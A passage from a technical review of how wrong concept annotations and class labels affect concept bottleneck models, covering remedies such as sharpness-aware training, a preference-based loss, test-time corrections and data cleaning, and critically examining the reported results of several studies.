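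More elaborate models show the same pattern. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which gives the label predictor more information. In Park and colleagues' tests at 40% noise, the CEM reached 54.5% task accuracy and 60.0% concept accuracy on CUB.

Independent training does not preserve explanations either. Park and colleagues also used the concept alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal representations match the true concepts. On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% to 58.4% at 40% noise, a much larger drop than in concept accuracy.

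### Sharpness-aware training

Some remedies leave the wrong annotations in place and try to make the model less sensitive to them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by replacing the usual training objective with

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \ell(w + \varepsilon)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the training loss and $\rho$ for the size of the perturbation. At each step, the optimiser moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters.

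Park and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, this adds a penalty on large internal activations and large final-layer weights. The penalty on activations grows with the square of the prediction error, so it is strongest on examples that the model gets badly wrong, which should include many mislabelled ones. The proof covers a two-layer network without the non-linear steps of a real image network, so it can only suggest why SAM might help InceptionV3.

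On CUB with independent training, the gains were modest:

| Noise rate | Ordinary training (%) | With SAM (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7 | 61.8 | 25% |
| 20% | 50.3 | 54.2 | 16% |
| 30% | 23.3 | 28.5 | 10% |
| 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1% |

The shares again use the ordinary clean model as the reference, which favors SAM. At 40% noise, SAM raises accuracy on the susceptible concepts from 39.6% to 43.7% and hardly changes it on the others. This gain is useful because the susceptible concepts are the most important ones, but 43.7% is still poor accuracy.

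SAM's benefit also depends on the dataset, training method and image network. On CUB, it added an average of 4.0 points to sequential training but only 0.8 to joint training. On AwA2, it helped joint training most, adding 5.1 points. With ViT-B/16, a different image network, SAM raised CUB task accuracy at 20% noise from 31.1% to 47.3%. With the smaller ResNet-18, accuracy at 40% noise was 0.5% with SAM, slightly below the 0.9% with ordinary training.

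Park and colleagues compared SAM with two other remedies for noisy labels. Label smoothing trains the model on targets slightly less extreme than 0 and 1, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss term that limits the effect of wrong labels. They conclude that SAM was consistently better, but their figures only partly support this. At 10% noise, SAM led clearly, with 67.7% task accuracy against about 60% for each of the others. At 30% noise, symmetric cross-entropy reached 27.0% and SAM 26.6%. At 20% noise, SAM scored 50.4% in this comparison, about the same as ordinary training in the main experiment. A different choice of training settings can produce a gain of 4 points or more.

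### A preference-based loss

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the concept loss instead. They point out that training can make even correct annotations wrong, because training code usually crops photographs at random. If a crop cuts off a bird's tail, the annotation still describes the tail.

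Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The annotation counts as the better answer, and the worse one is a value drawn at random from the model's own estimate. A concept estimated at 0.7, for example, is drawn as "present" 70% of the time. If the drawn value matches the annotation, the model learns nothing from that concept at that step; otherwise, the update is the same as with the ordinary loss.

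Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the annotated value. The ordinary loss pushes the concept's raw score towards the annotation with strength $1-q$. CPO applies this push only when the value drawn from the model differs from the annotation, which has probability $1-q$, so the average strength is $(1-q)^2$. Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise therefore shifts the CPO gradient less than it shifts the ordinary gradient.

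The proof explains less than it seems to because it compares absolute distances. CPO gradients are never larger than ordinary ones, so noise moves them less, but halving the ordinary loss would satisfy the same inequality. The relative influence of correct and wrong annotations matters more. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a correct annotation and 0.1 to a wrong one, the wrong annotation's gradient is 9 times as large as the correct one's under the ordinary loss (0.9 against 0.1) and 81 times as large under CPO (0.81 against 0.01).

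A better explanation may be that CPO's push weakens sooner. Once the model gives a wrong annotation a probability of 0.7, the push towards that annotation is 0.3 in ordinary training but only 0.09 in CPO, so CPO does less to make the model memorise it completely. This fits Penaloza and colleagues' observation that CPO models tend to give less extreme estimates, especially when something hides the bird.

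The experiments are more convincing. The table shows results for jointly trained models on CUB, where the concept annotations contain errors within families of related concepts and all class labels are correct. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a photograph with a concept gets a higher estimate for it than a photograph without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Concept groups altered | Task accuracy, ordinary loss (%) | Task accuracy, CPO (%) | Concept AUC, ordinary loss | Concept AUC, CPO |
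|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 80.0 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 79.6 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 79.3 | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1 | 78.4 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2 | 78.0 | 0.652 | 0.695 |

At 40% noise, the ordinary model loses 7.1 points of task accuracy, while the CPO model loses only 2.0. CPO recovers 138% of the loss when measured against the ordinary clean model. This figure exceeds 100% because CPO is also more accurate without noise. CPO recovers 83% when measured against a clean model that also uses it, still far more than SAM does.

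CPO preserves a joint model's class predictions much better than its concept predictions. With CPO, the concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695, nearly as large a drop as with the ordinary loss.

Penaloza and colleagues also tried a more realistic pattern, in which the chance of a flip rose from 10% for the annotations the original CUB workers were most certain about to 40% for those they were least certain about. The ordinary model reached 73.3% and the CPO model 79.3%. On AwA2, CPO had no advantage at 40% group noise. The two models scored 87.8% and 87.7%, and CPO had dropped further from its score on clean data.

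Between 10% and 40% noise, the ordinary model in the table loses 6 points of task accuracy, whereas Park and colleagues measured a 25-point loss for joint training on CUB. Altering 40% of concept groups, as in the table, probably changes fewer cells than flipping 40% of all annotations. But Park and colleagues also corrupted the class labels, which are correct in the table's experiment, and under joint training wrong class labels affect how $g$ is trained. The finding that label noise is mild may therefore not hold for joint models. These experiments also don't show whether CPO would help under independent training, where concept noise does the most damage.

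### Correcting concepts at test time

CBMs also allow a person to overwrite wrong concept estimates for a new photograph, after which $f$ computes the class again. Checking 112 concepts per bird is impractical, so the order matters. Park and colleagues took several rules for choosing concepts from *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). The most successful practical rule starts with the most uncertain estimates, those closest to 0.5. On CUB it gave the following task accuracies in per cent:

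| Concepts corrected per photograph | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 50.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 at random | 75.6 | 56.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 most uncertain | 81.8 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| 5 most uncertain, with SAM | 86.2 | 75.2 | 8.0 |
| 10 most uncertain, with SAM | 90.9 | 85.1 | 12.4 |

At 20% noise, five corrections and SAM bring the model to 75.2%, slightly above the clean model without either. The clean model reaches 86.2% with the same treatment, so the noise still lowers the result by 11 points, compared with 24 before treatment. At 40% noise, the treatment makes almost no difference.

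Correcting the most susceptible concepts first works even better. At 20% and 30% noise, correcting just one can raise accuracy by around 10 points, and correcting fewer than five often matches the clean model's accuracy. But finding these concepts requires a model trained on clean data, which would make the corrections unnecessary. Uncertainty is an imperfect substitute for susceptibility. Among susceptible concepts, its correlation with the drop in accuracy is 0.41 at 10% noise and about 0.30 at 20% and 30%. Park and colleagues prove that the rankings by uncertainty and susceptibility agree when deviations from a simple linear relation are small, but they assume that all concepts have about equal weight in $f$. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their finding that a few susceptible concepts carry the largest weights.

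The person making the corrections can also be wrong. A few false corrections reduce accuracy only slightly in a model trained on clean data, but markedly in one trained on noisy data.

With joint training, a correct value can also mislead the model. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a "curved beak" score that reflects signs of the species elsewhere in the photograph. The label predictor $f$ has learned to use that score as evidence of the species, so a person who corrects it after looking at the beak gives $f$ a number that means something different from the scores it was trained on.

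Noise also limits what corrections can achieve. If a person corrects all 112 concepts, $g$ no longer matters, and any remaining errors come from $f$. With all concepts corrected, the independently trained CUB model's accuracy is 99.8% without noise, and falls to 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% as the noise rate rises to 40%. At 40% noise, it is well below the 74.3% that the clean model reaches without corrections.

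Park and colleagues tracked how noise changed the weights of $f$ for one species, Le Conte's sparrow. At 20% noise, the most influential concepts kept roughly their original order. At 40%, "grey back" had lost most of its weight, and "orange upper tail" had become one of the five most influential concepts, with a negative weight.

The small number of photographs per species can explain why the ceiling drops suddenly after 30% noise. By the same calculation as for the majority vote, a concept that a species lacks has a 9.7% chance, at 40% noise, of being marked "present" in most of its training photographs. If about 100 of the 112 concepts are absent, about 10 of them will look typical of the species by accident, roughly as many as the true concepts that survive the noise. At 30% noise the chance is only 0.6%, which gives less than one false concept per species. The wrong class labels in these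 experiments make this worse, because they mix in photographs of other species. Correcting the concepts of a new photograph does not change the weights of $f$, so $f$ will make the same kind of mistake on the next photograph.

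## What wrong class labels do to a model

Park and colleagues' CBMs lost comparatively little accuracy when only the class labels were wrong. This is partly because any classifier, whether or not it uses concepts, can tolerate a great many wrong labels if it has enough data and the errors are spread randomly over the other classes.

### When random mislabelling is harmless

Let $K$ be the number of classes and $p$ the noise rate, and suppose that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes. For an image $x$, let $\pi_k(x)$ be the probability that the true class is $k$. The recorded label is $k$ either because the true class is $k$ and its label survived, or because the true class is something else and its label happened to land on $k$:

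$$\tilde\pi_k(x) = (1-p)\,\pi_k(x) + \frac{p}{K-1}\big(1-\pi_k(x)\big) = \Big(1-\frac{pK}{K-1}\Big)\pi_k(x) + \frac{p}{K-1}$$

The last term is the same for every class, and the factor in front of $\pi_k(x)$ is positive as long as

$$p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Below that rate, the noise shrinks the differences between the class probabilities but keeps their order, so the most probable class is still the most common label. The rate is 50% with two classes and 99.5% with 200.

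Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that a classifier trained with symmetric label noise ends up as accurate as the best possible classifier for clean labels if its probability estimates approach the correct values as the data grow. This holds even if the noise rate is unknown. They also trained image networks on two ten-class datasets, and accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%.

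Some papers define the noise rate differently, which matters when there are few classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing a label, with some probability, by a random draw from all the classes, including the original one. With two classes, replacing 40% of labels this way makes only 20% of all labels wrong. The rates below count only labels that are actually wrong.

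### How much information a flip destroys

With 200 classes and a noise rate of 40%, 60% of a class's examples keep the correct label. If the errors are spread evenly, each of the other classes gets 0.4/199 of the labels, or about 0.2%, so the correct label is still about 300 times as common as any other. A concept has only two values, so all the errors fall on the one alternative, and the split is 60% to 40%.

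Mutual information puts a number on this difference. It measures, in bits, how much the recorded value reduces uncertainty about the true one. If all $K$ values are equally common, it equals

$$I = \log_2 K - H(p) - p\log_2(K-1), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Dividing by $\log_2 K$, the information in a correct annotation, gives the share that survives:

| Noise rate | Class label, 200 classes | Concept, two values |
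|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 53% |
| 20% | 71% | 28% |
| 30% | 58% | 12% |
| 40% | 47% | 3% |

By this measure, 10% noise damages a concept annotation about as much as 40% noise damages a class label. The shares apply to single annotations. A photograph has 112 concept annotations and only one class label, but the concepts overlap a good deal in what they reveal about the species, so their information does not simply add up.

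### Limited data

Priebe and colleagues' theorem applies as the amount of data grows without limit. If a model has only five training photographs that look alike, and each annotation has a 40% chance of being wrong, the true class among 200 is the single most common label 91% of the time. For a two-valued concept, the majority of the five annotations is right only 68% of the time. With so few photographs, wrong class labels can still mislead the model, though less often than wrong concept labels.

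Recent measurements on text show the effect of limited data. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a network with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples.) A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and their labels. Khan and Misri flipped some of the training labels and tested on 1,065 other messages whose labels they left alone. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier that counts short sequences of words and characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

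| Training labels flipped | Laya | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1 | 66.4 |
| 20%, to an easily confused option | 79.4 | 75.8 |

Each noisy Laya score comes from a single training run. The tiny loss at 10% noise is consistent with a true loss of anywhere from zero to 1.7 points.

With half as many messages, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, as one would expect if the flips cancel out less well in small datasets. Khan and Misri also estimate that the full set with 20% random flips was about as useful for training as 1,098 correctly labelled messages. Roughly 2,270 of its labels were still correct, so the wrong ones apparently harmed the model rather than just adding nothing. The estimate depends on one run and a fitted curve, and is accurate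 only to an order of magnitude.

### Memorisation

Wrong labels can harm a model because a large network can memorize them. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, describe how a network usually learns clean, simple patterns first and only later overfits the wrong labels.

The standard loss explains this order. As with concepts, it pushes up the score of the recorded class, but less strongly as the model gives that class a higher probability. Early on, all the pushes are strong. Correct labels on similar images push in the same direction, while wrong labels are scattered over many classes, so their pushes largely cancel out. Later, the network may give the true class of a typical training image a probability of 0.99. A correct label then pushes with a strength of only 0.01, while a wrong label still pushes with a strength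 of almost 1, about 100 times as much. The mislabelled images therefore come to dominate training, and a network with enough parameters can fit each of them individually.

The harm from memorising wrong labels depends on how much each one affects the model's predictions for other images. At one extreme, a model could give every new image the label of the most similar training image. With 40% of labels wrong, it would get about 40% of its otherwise correct answers wrong, because it relies on a single label instead of averaging over several. At the other extreme, a network could memorise each mislabelled image without changing its answer for any other, and lose no accuracy on new images. Real networks fall between the two, so stopping training early helps if one can tell when memorisation begins.

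Wrong labels also make language models perform worse. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned three older models on three tasks with wrong answers in the training data. One task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Another was to answer a question from a passage of text, and here the corruption replaced the correct answer with one from elsewhere in the training data. F1 on this task measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so it differs from a classifier's F1. The table omits the third task, translation from English to French, because they scored it by neither accuracy nor F1.

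| Model and measure | No noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, review accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, review accuracy (%) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, review accuracy (%) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-2, answer F1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2, answer F1 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2, answer F1 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

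On the reviews, which have only two classes, every model's largest drop comes between 30% and 40% noise, as the rate nears the 50% limit. Individual scores are not very reliable, though. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% of labels flipped than with none, and its F1 on questions is far lower at 30% noise than at 40%. Such differences are more likely to come from variation between training runs than from the label noise.

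Li and Sen also added typing errors to the reviews without changing the labels. This changed accuracy by less than half a point at every rate they tried, so for these models label errors mattered far more than small errors in the input.

Li and Sen's own check does not support an earlier finding, which they cite, that models memorise less when trained with low-rank adaptation. This method freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, and one might expect less memorisation when training can change only a few parameters. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 reached 75.5% when they trained all its parameters and 73.9% when they trained only an add-on.

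### Why a small label predictor memorises less

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to change its answer for one training example and keep it for similar ones. A linear label predictor with few concepts can rarely do this, because it uses the same weights for every example. With 27 concepts and two classes, it has 28 adjustable numbers. By a classical result on linear classifiers, it can fit twice that many randomly labelled examples, or 56, about half the time. With 600 examples, it has to compromise, and its answers follow the majority label among similar examples.

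Linearity alone does not protect a model from wrong labels. Khan and Misri's linear classifier lost 19.5 points at 40% noise, more than twice as much as Laya. It has a separate weight for each of a great many text fragments, so if a fragment occurs in only one message, the classifier can use that weight to fit the message's wrong label. A CBM's label predictor resists wrong labels because it has few inputs and many examples share them.

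#### A test with Sudoku boards

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a synthetic benchmark in which they know every concept and the exact rule that connects concepts to classes. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and 3-by-3 block, and each records whether that group contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true:

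$$y = \prod_{j=1}^{27} c_j$$

Each run uses 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. To make an invalid board, the generator takes a valid one and applies between one and nine changes, such as swapping two entries. For the experiment on label noise, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the models the digits directly and flipped between 0% and 30% of the training labels, in steps of five points. They compared three models, using ten random seeds:

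| Model | How it gets from concepts to the class | Loss of accuracy at 30% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with a fixed rule | multiplies the 27 concepts | none |
| CBM with a learned label predictor | logistic regression, a linear model trained on the annotated concepts | about 5 points |
| Ordinary network | no concepts; predicts validity from the digits | about 20 points |

The first result follows from the design, because no part of the fixed-rule model trains on class labels and so flipping them cannot affect it. The result is still useful in practice, because people in some jobs know the rule. For example, an office that checks whether every mandatory section of a form has an answer does not need to learn from examples what "complete" means.

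As in CUB, the learned predictor is well protected because all valid boards have the same 27 concept values. At 30% noise, about 210 of the roughly 300 valid training boards are still labelled valid. The five lost points probably come from invalid boards that break only a few rules. Their concepts are nearly the same as those of a valid board, so a linear score separates the two only if the weights and the offset are just right. Wrong labels can only make this separation harder. In another experiment on this benchmark, with no flipped labels and every concept correct, the learned predictor still gave boards that broke two rules an average probability of 0.89 of being valid.

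The gap between 5 and 20 points overstates the benefit of a small $f$, because the CBMs also trained on 16,200 correct concept annotations (27 per board), while the ordinary network had only the 600 class labels. The benchmark therefore shows that clean concepts can protect a model from bad class labels, but a careless annotator may well get both wrong. Joint training would also weaken the protection, because it trains $g$ on the wrong labels, and $g$ has far more capacity to memorise them than $f$.

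### Mislabelling that follows a pattern

People seldom choose wrong labels at random. They confuse one sparrow with another sparrow, not with a pelican. Suppose that an image leaves no doubt about the true class and that its wrong labels fall evenly on $s$ other classes. The true class keeps a share of $1-p$ and each rival gets $p/s$, so the true class stays the most common label as long as

$$p < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

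If the errors spread over all $K-1$ other classes, the limit is the one derived above. If they all go to a single class, the limit is 50%, however many classes there are. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this limit the tipping point because accuracy falls steeply beyond it. In their experiments with artificial data, the tipping point depended on the number of classes that received the errors, as the formula predicts, and not on the total number of classes.

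When two classes overlap, harm can begin well below the tipping point, because a small bias in the labels is enough to change which class appears more likely in a close case. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform random label flips keep the same class most likely for every possible data distribution.

In the last row of Khan and Misri's results, flipping 20% of labels to one fixed, easily confused option lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random flips at the same rate. They chose the confusable options from the errors of clean models on the test messages, which may slightly exaggerate the drop. To see which pattern real errors resemble, they had a second language model label the test messages. Among 33 disagreements on questions with a choice of options, it picked the confusable one 16 times (48%), compared with the 27% expected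 from a random choice among the wrong options. A stricter count, which ignored all the disputed messages when choosing the confusable options, gave 11. The errors may lean towards confusable classes, but 33 cases are too few to say how strongly.

Errors can also depend on the individual image. If 10% of all labels are wrong and the errors all fall on the same 15% of the images, two thirds of the labels in that group are wrong. If those errors also share one wrong class, the model learns that class for the whole group, and more data of the same kind makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

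Oyen and colleagues tested several patterns of this type on points from ten artificial classes. In the most harmful pattern, the clearest examples of a class were the most likely to be mislabelled, and they were given the label of the most plausible alternative. This lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. But they designed the pattern as a worst case, and people probably mislabel ambiguous examples more often than clear ones.

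### A rare class, accuracy and F1

A common and costly pattern runs in one direction only. Doctors who label skin lesions may overlook some melanomas but hardly ever call a harmless mole a melanoma. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that lesion $x$ is a melanoma, $\alpha$ the share of melanomas recorded as harmless, and $\beta$ the share of harmless lesions recorded as melanoma. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the probability that the recorded label is "melanoma":

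$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\eta(x) + \beta$$

With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, this is $0.6\,\eta(x)$. A model that learns these labels perfectly and uses a threshold of 0.5 therefore predicts "melanoma" only when the true probability exceeds $0.5/0.6$, or about 83%.

Suppose that 1,000 test lesions, 100 of them melanomas, fall into four groups that the model can tell apart:

| Appearance | Lesions | Melanomas | True probability | Learned probability |
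|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% |
| Suspicious | 40 | 28 | 70% | 42% |
| Slightly unusual | 50 | 10 | 20% | 12% |
| Typical harmless mole | 850 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A model trained on correct labels predicts "melanoma" for the first two groups. After the mislabelling, it does so only for the first:

| | Correct labels | 40% of melanomas mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 85 | 57 |
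| Melanomas missed | 15 | 43 |
| False alarms | 15 | 3 |
| Harmless lesions recognised | 885 | 897 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| F1 for melanoma | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, although the model now misses almost three times as many melanomas. The F1 score for melanoma falls by 0.14. The average F1 over both classes falls less, from 0.92 to 0.84, because the model still recognises nearly all the harmless lesions.

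Only 4% of all labels are wrong in this example, since melanomas make up a tenth of the data. Given enough data, random flips at 4% would not change any decisions. If doctors overlooked half the melanomas, 5% of all labels would be wrong, and the learned probability would stay below 0.5 even for typical cases, so the model would never predict melanoma. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but its F1 for melanoma would be zero.

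The noise has not changed the order of the four groups, so someone who knows that 40% of melanomas are mislabelled can restore every figure in the first column by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, without correcting any labels. In practice, this share is hard to know, and a network that has memorised wrong labels may no longer rank the lesions correctly.

Uniform flips can cause a similar problem when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) gives an example in which uniform flips change the best classifier, even though the two classes are easy to separate. Similarly, a clinic may want to examine every lesion with more than a 25% chance of being a melanoma. If each training label has a 30% chance of being flipped, the model learns a probability of $0.4\,\eta(x) + 0.3$, where $\eta(x)$ is the true probability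 of melanoma. This is at least 0.3 even for a lesion that is certainly harmless, so the clinic would call back every patient.

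## Removing errors whose location is known

Researchers who add errors to a dataset know which entries are wrong, so they can test cleaning under ideal conditions. Their results suggest an upper limit on how well cleaning can work when the errors must first be found.

### What each repair costs

A wrong concept annotation is the easiest error to repair because it has only two possible values. If "present" is wrong, "absent" is right. Reversing the entry discards no data, and reversing all the wrong entries restores the original dataset exactly.

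A wrong class label is harder to correct than a wrong concept label, because knowing that a bird is not a crow leaves 199 other possible species. Hu et al. and Lin et al. therefore delete the image from the training of both $g$ and $f$. But sequential training doesn't use class labels to train $g$, so they could drop the image from the training of $f$ alone and still use its 112 concept annotations to train $g$.

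On CUB, when only the class labels were wrong, correcting them would have taken almost no effort, because a label predictor trained on clean data predicts the right species from the true concept vector 99.8% of the time. This would not work for OAI, where concepts vary within a grade.

Deleting a concept discards the correct entries in its column along with the wrong ones. To measure the effect on performance on CUB, Hu and colleagues ranked the concepts with influence functions, which estimate how removing or altering part of the training data would change a trained model's parameters. They then deleted between one and ten of the most or least influential concepts and retrained. Deleting the ten most influential concepts lowered F1 by more than 0.025 (from about 0.780 to below 0.755, according to Lin and colleagues), while deleting the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005.

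How much deleting a bad column hurts performance depends on which column it is. Park and colleagues found that the concepts most damaged by noise are largely those with the most weight in $f$. These are the columns one would most want to delete, but deleting them probably also hurts performance the most. Correcting them is better if anyone can supply the right values. Otherwise, it may be better to keep a moderately noisy column, since randomly flipping 10% of its values still leaves about half of its information.

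Other experiments by Lin and colleagues give the cost of deleting correct data. All scores are F1 after full retraining:

| Training data | CUB | OAI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.799 | 0.880 |
| One concept annotation altered in 3% of images | 0.797 | 0.883 |
| 3% of images deleted at random | 0.784 | 0.881 |
| Concepts deleted at random (10 of 112 in CUB, 1 of 10 in OAI) | 0.781 | 0.845 |

Removing one concept from OAI reduces performance more than removing ten from CUB, probably because CUB has many overlapping concepts (a bird with a black back often has black wings too), while OAI has only ten clinical signs. Deleting 3% of the images makes no visible difference in OAI. In CUB it appears to lower performance by 1.5 points, which is surprisingly large for 180 photographs, fewer than one per species. The spread between runs is only about 0.5 to 0.7 points, so chance alone doesn't explain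 the drop well. Perhaps the experiments differed in some other way.

### Corrupting, training and cleaning at three levels

The most direct test of removal is a four-step experiment that Hu and colleagues ran on CUB and Lin and colleagues later described with figures.

Lin and colleagues corrupted the training data at one level at a time. For concept-level corruption, they chose 10% of the concepts (about 11 columns) and flipped their values in some of the images. For label-level corruption, they gave 10% of the images (about 599) a wrong class label. For concept-label-level corruption, they flipped 10% of the individual concept annotations across the dataset.

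Second, they trained a CBM on each corrupted dataset. Third, they removed the errors by deleting the columns, deleting the images or correcting the annotations, depending on the level of the error. They did this both by retraining from scratch on the cleaned data and by making a quick edit that uses influence functions to estimate the retrained parameters. Finally, they compared the models before and after removal.

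Cleaning helped at all three levels. The largest loss came from wrong class labels, and this is the only level for which Lin and colleagues state the scores before and after:

| Level | Before removal | After removal by the quick edit | Gap between edit and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | accuracy 0.773, F1 0.769 | accuracy 0.796, F1 0.782 | under 0.002 in accuracy |
| Single concept annotations | not stated | higher than before | under 0.003 in F1 |
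| Whole concepts | not stated | higher than before | small |

The gap of under 0.002 comes from a version of the experiment in which they removed the errors in ten rounds.

A gain of 0.023 in accuracy means about 133 more correct answers on the 5,794 test photographs. This gain is net of any harm from the repair, which also took 599 correctly annotated images away from $g$. F1 rose by only slightly more than half as much, although the two scores usually move together on CUB, and neither paper explains the difference.

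Deleting 11 error-free columns would normally lower the score or leave it unchanged. Removal at the concept level improved the score, so the flipped values must have lowered it more than the correct values in those columns raised it.

Retraining after correcting single annotations is almost guaranteed to improve the model. If the researchers restored every flipped value, the "cleaned" dataset is the original one, and the retrained model never saw an error. It therefore recovers 100% of the lost performance by construction, apart from variation between runs. The comparison can show how much the errors reduced performance and how closely the quick edit imitates retraining, but not whether correction works.

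### How much of the loss came back

Lin and colleagues do not report a clean score next to their results for class labels, but their other CUB experiments offer three candidates for F1:

| Where the clean score comes from | Clean F1 | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the deletion of influential concepts | 0.780 | 118% |
| Model with one annotation altered in 3% of images | 0.797 | 46% |
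| Model trained on the complete data | 0.799 | 44% |

In the second case, only about 180 of 671,328 annotations differ from the original, so the model is effectively clean. The three candidates come from one research group and one dataset, yet they still don't establish whether removal recovered less than half of the lost performance or all of it. One more training run would have provided the missing number.

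Lin and colleagues write that their edit "retains over 99% of the recovery gain" of full retraining. The gaps they report do not support this. For class labels, the edit raised accuracy by 0.023. If retraining did better by 0.002, its gain was 0.025, and the edit achieved

$$\frac{0.023}{0.025} = 92\%$$

of it. To reach 99%, the gap would have to be about 0.0002. At the level of single annotations, where the F1 gap may be as large as 0.003, retraining would have to raise F1 by 0.3 for the edit to retain 99% of the gain. The gaps are upper limits, so the true share for class labels could be higher than 92%, but nothing in the paper establishes 99%.

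The figure does match the ratio of the final scores (0.796 / 0.798 = 99.7%). But that ratio is a poor measure of repair, because the unrepaired corrupted model already reaches 97% by the same calculation (0.773 / 0.798).

These results all come from one dataset, which is unusual because every image in a class has the same concept values. Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also tested their quick edit on other datasets, but there they altered or deleted data that was correct to begin with. Those tests measure how closely the edited model matches a retrained one, not whether removing errors helps.

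### Two studies that disagree

Park and colleagues found that concept noise caused nearly all the damage on CUB, while class-label noise caused very little. They also found that 10% noise of both kinds lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, wrong class labels did the most harm, and the losses at every noise level seem to have been a few points at most.

The two studies disagree even though both start from Koh and colleagues' architecture, and the missing clean score cannot explain the difference. Wrong class labels lowered accuracy to 77.3%, and accuracy fell less at the other levels, so the model trained on flipped concept annotations must have scored at least 77.3%. If the flips had lowered its accuracy by 16.6 points, a clean model would have to reach about 94%. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which has no bottleneck to limit its accuracy, reached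 only 82.5%.

#### The training scheme

Park and colleagues trained $g$ and $f$ independently, whereas Lin and colleagues give the formulas for sequential training, which is more robust to concept noise. Sequential training would also make $f$ more sensitive to wrong class labels, because the outputs of $g$ differ slightly between photographs, so $f$ can fit individual errors to some extent.

But sequential training does not explain enough of the difference. Assuming its clean accuracy was close to that of independent training, it still lost about 8 points at 10% noise in Park and colleagues' tests. By the same reasoning as before, Lin and colleagues' clean model would then need an accuracy of about 85%, which is still higher than the ordinary network's.

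Joint training would fit these results better. Wrong class labels would then distort $g$ and do more harm, while concept noise would lower task accuracy much less. When Penaloza and colleagues altered 10% of concept groups under joint training, the model lost only 1.2 points. Lin and colleagues' accuracy of 79.6% after removal is also closer to the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues measured for a clean joint model than to the 75.7% they measured for a sequential one. Lin and colleagues' code may have trained the two parts together despite the formulas in their paper, but this is a guess from the scores, and a well-tuned sequential model might also reach 79.6%.

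#### The number of flips

The two accounts of the experiment leave some doubt about how many annotations were wrong. Lin and colleagues describe flipping 10% of all single annotations, or about 67,000. Hu and colleagues write that they flipped "10% of the total concepts". They then removed the errors in ten rounds, each time taking out one concept annotation from 1% of the images. That would repair only about 600 annotations, or 0.09% of all annotations. If those were the only errors, the average photograph had 0.1 wrong concepts, compared with 11 in Park and colleagues' experiment.

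Having so few errors would explain the small loss in performance, but correcting them should then have made no visible difference. Both papers nevertheless report an improvement, which could be variation between runs. Neither gives a spread for this experiment, and F1 varied by about 0.005 between runs in their other CUB experiments, so a small improvement is weak evidence that the correction helped.

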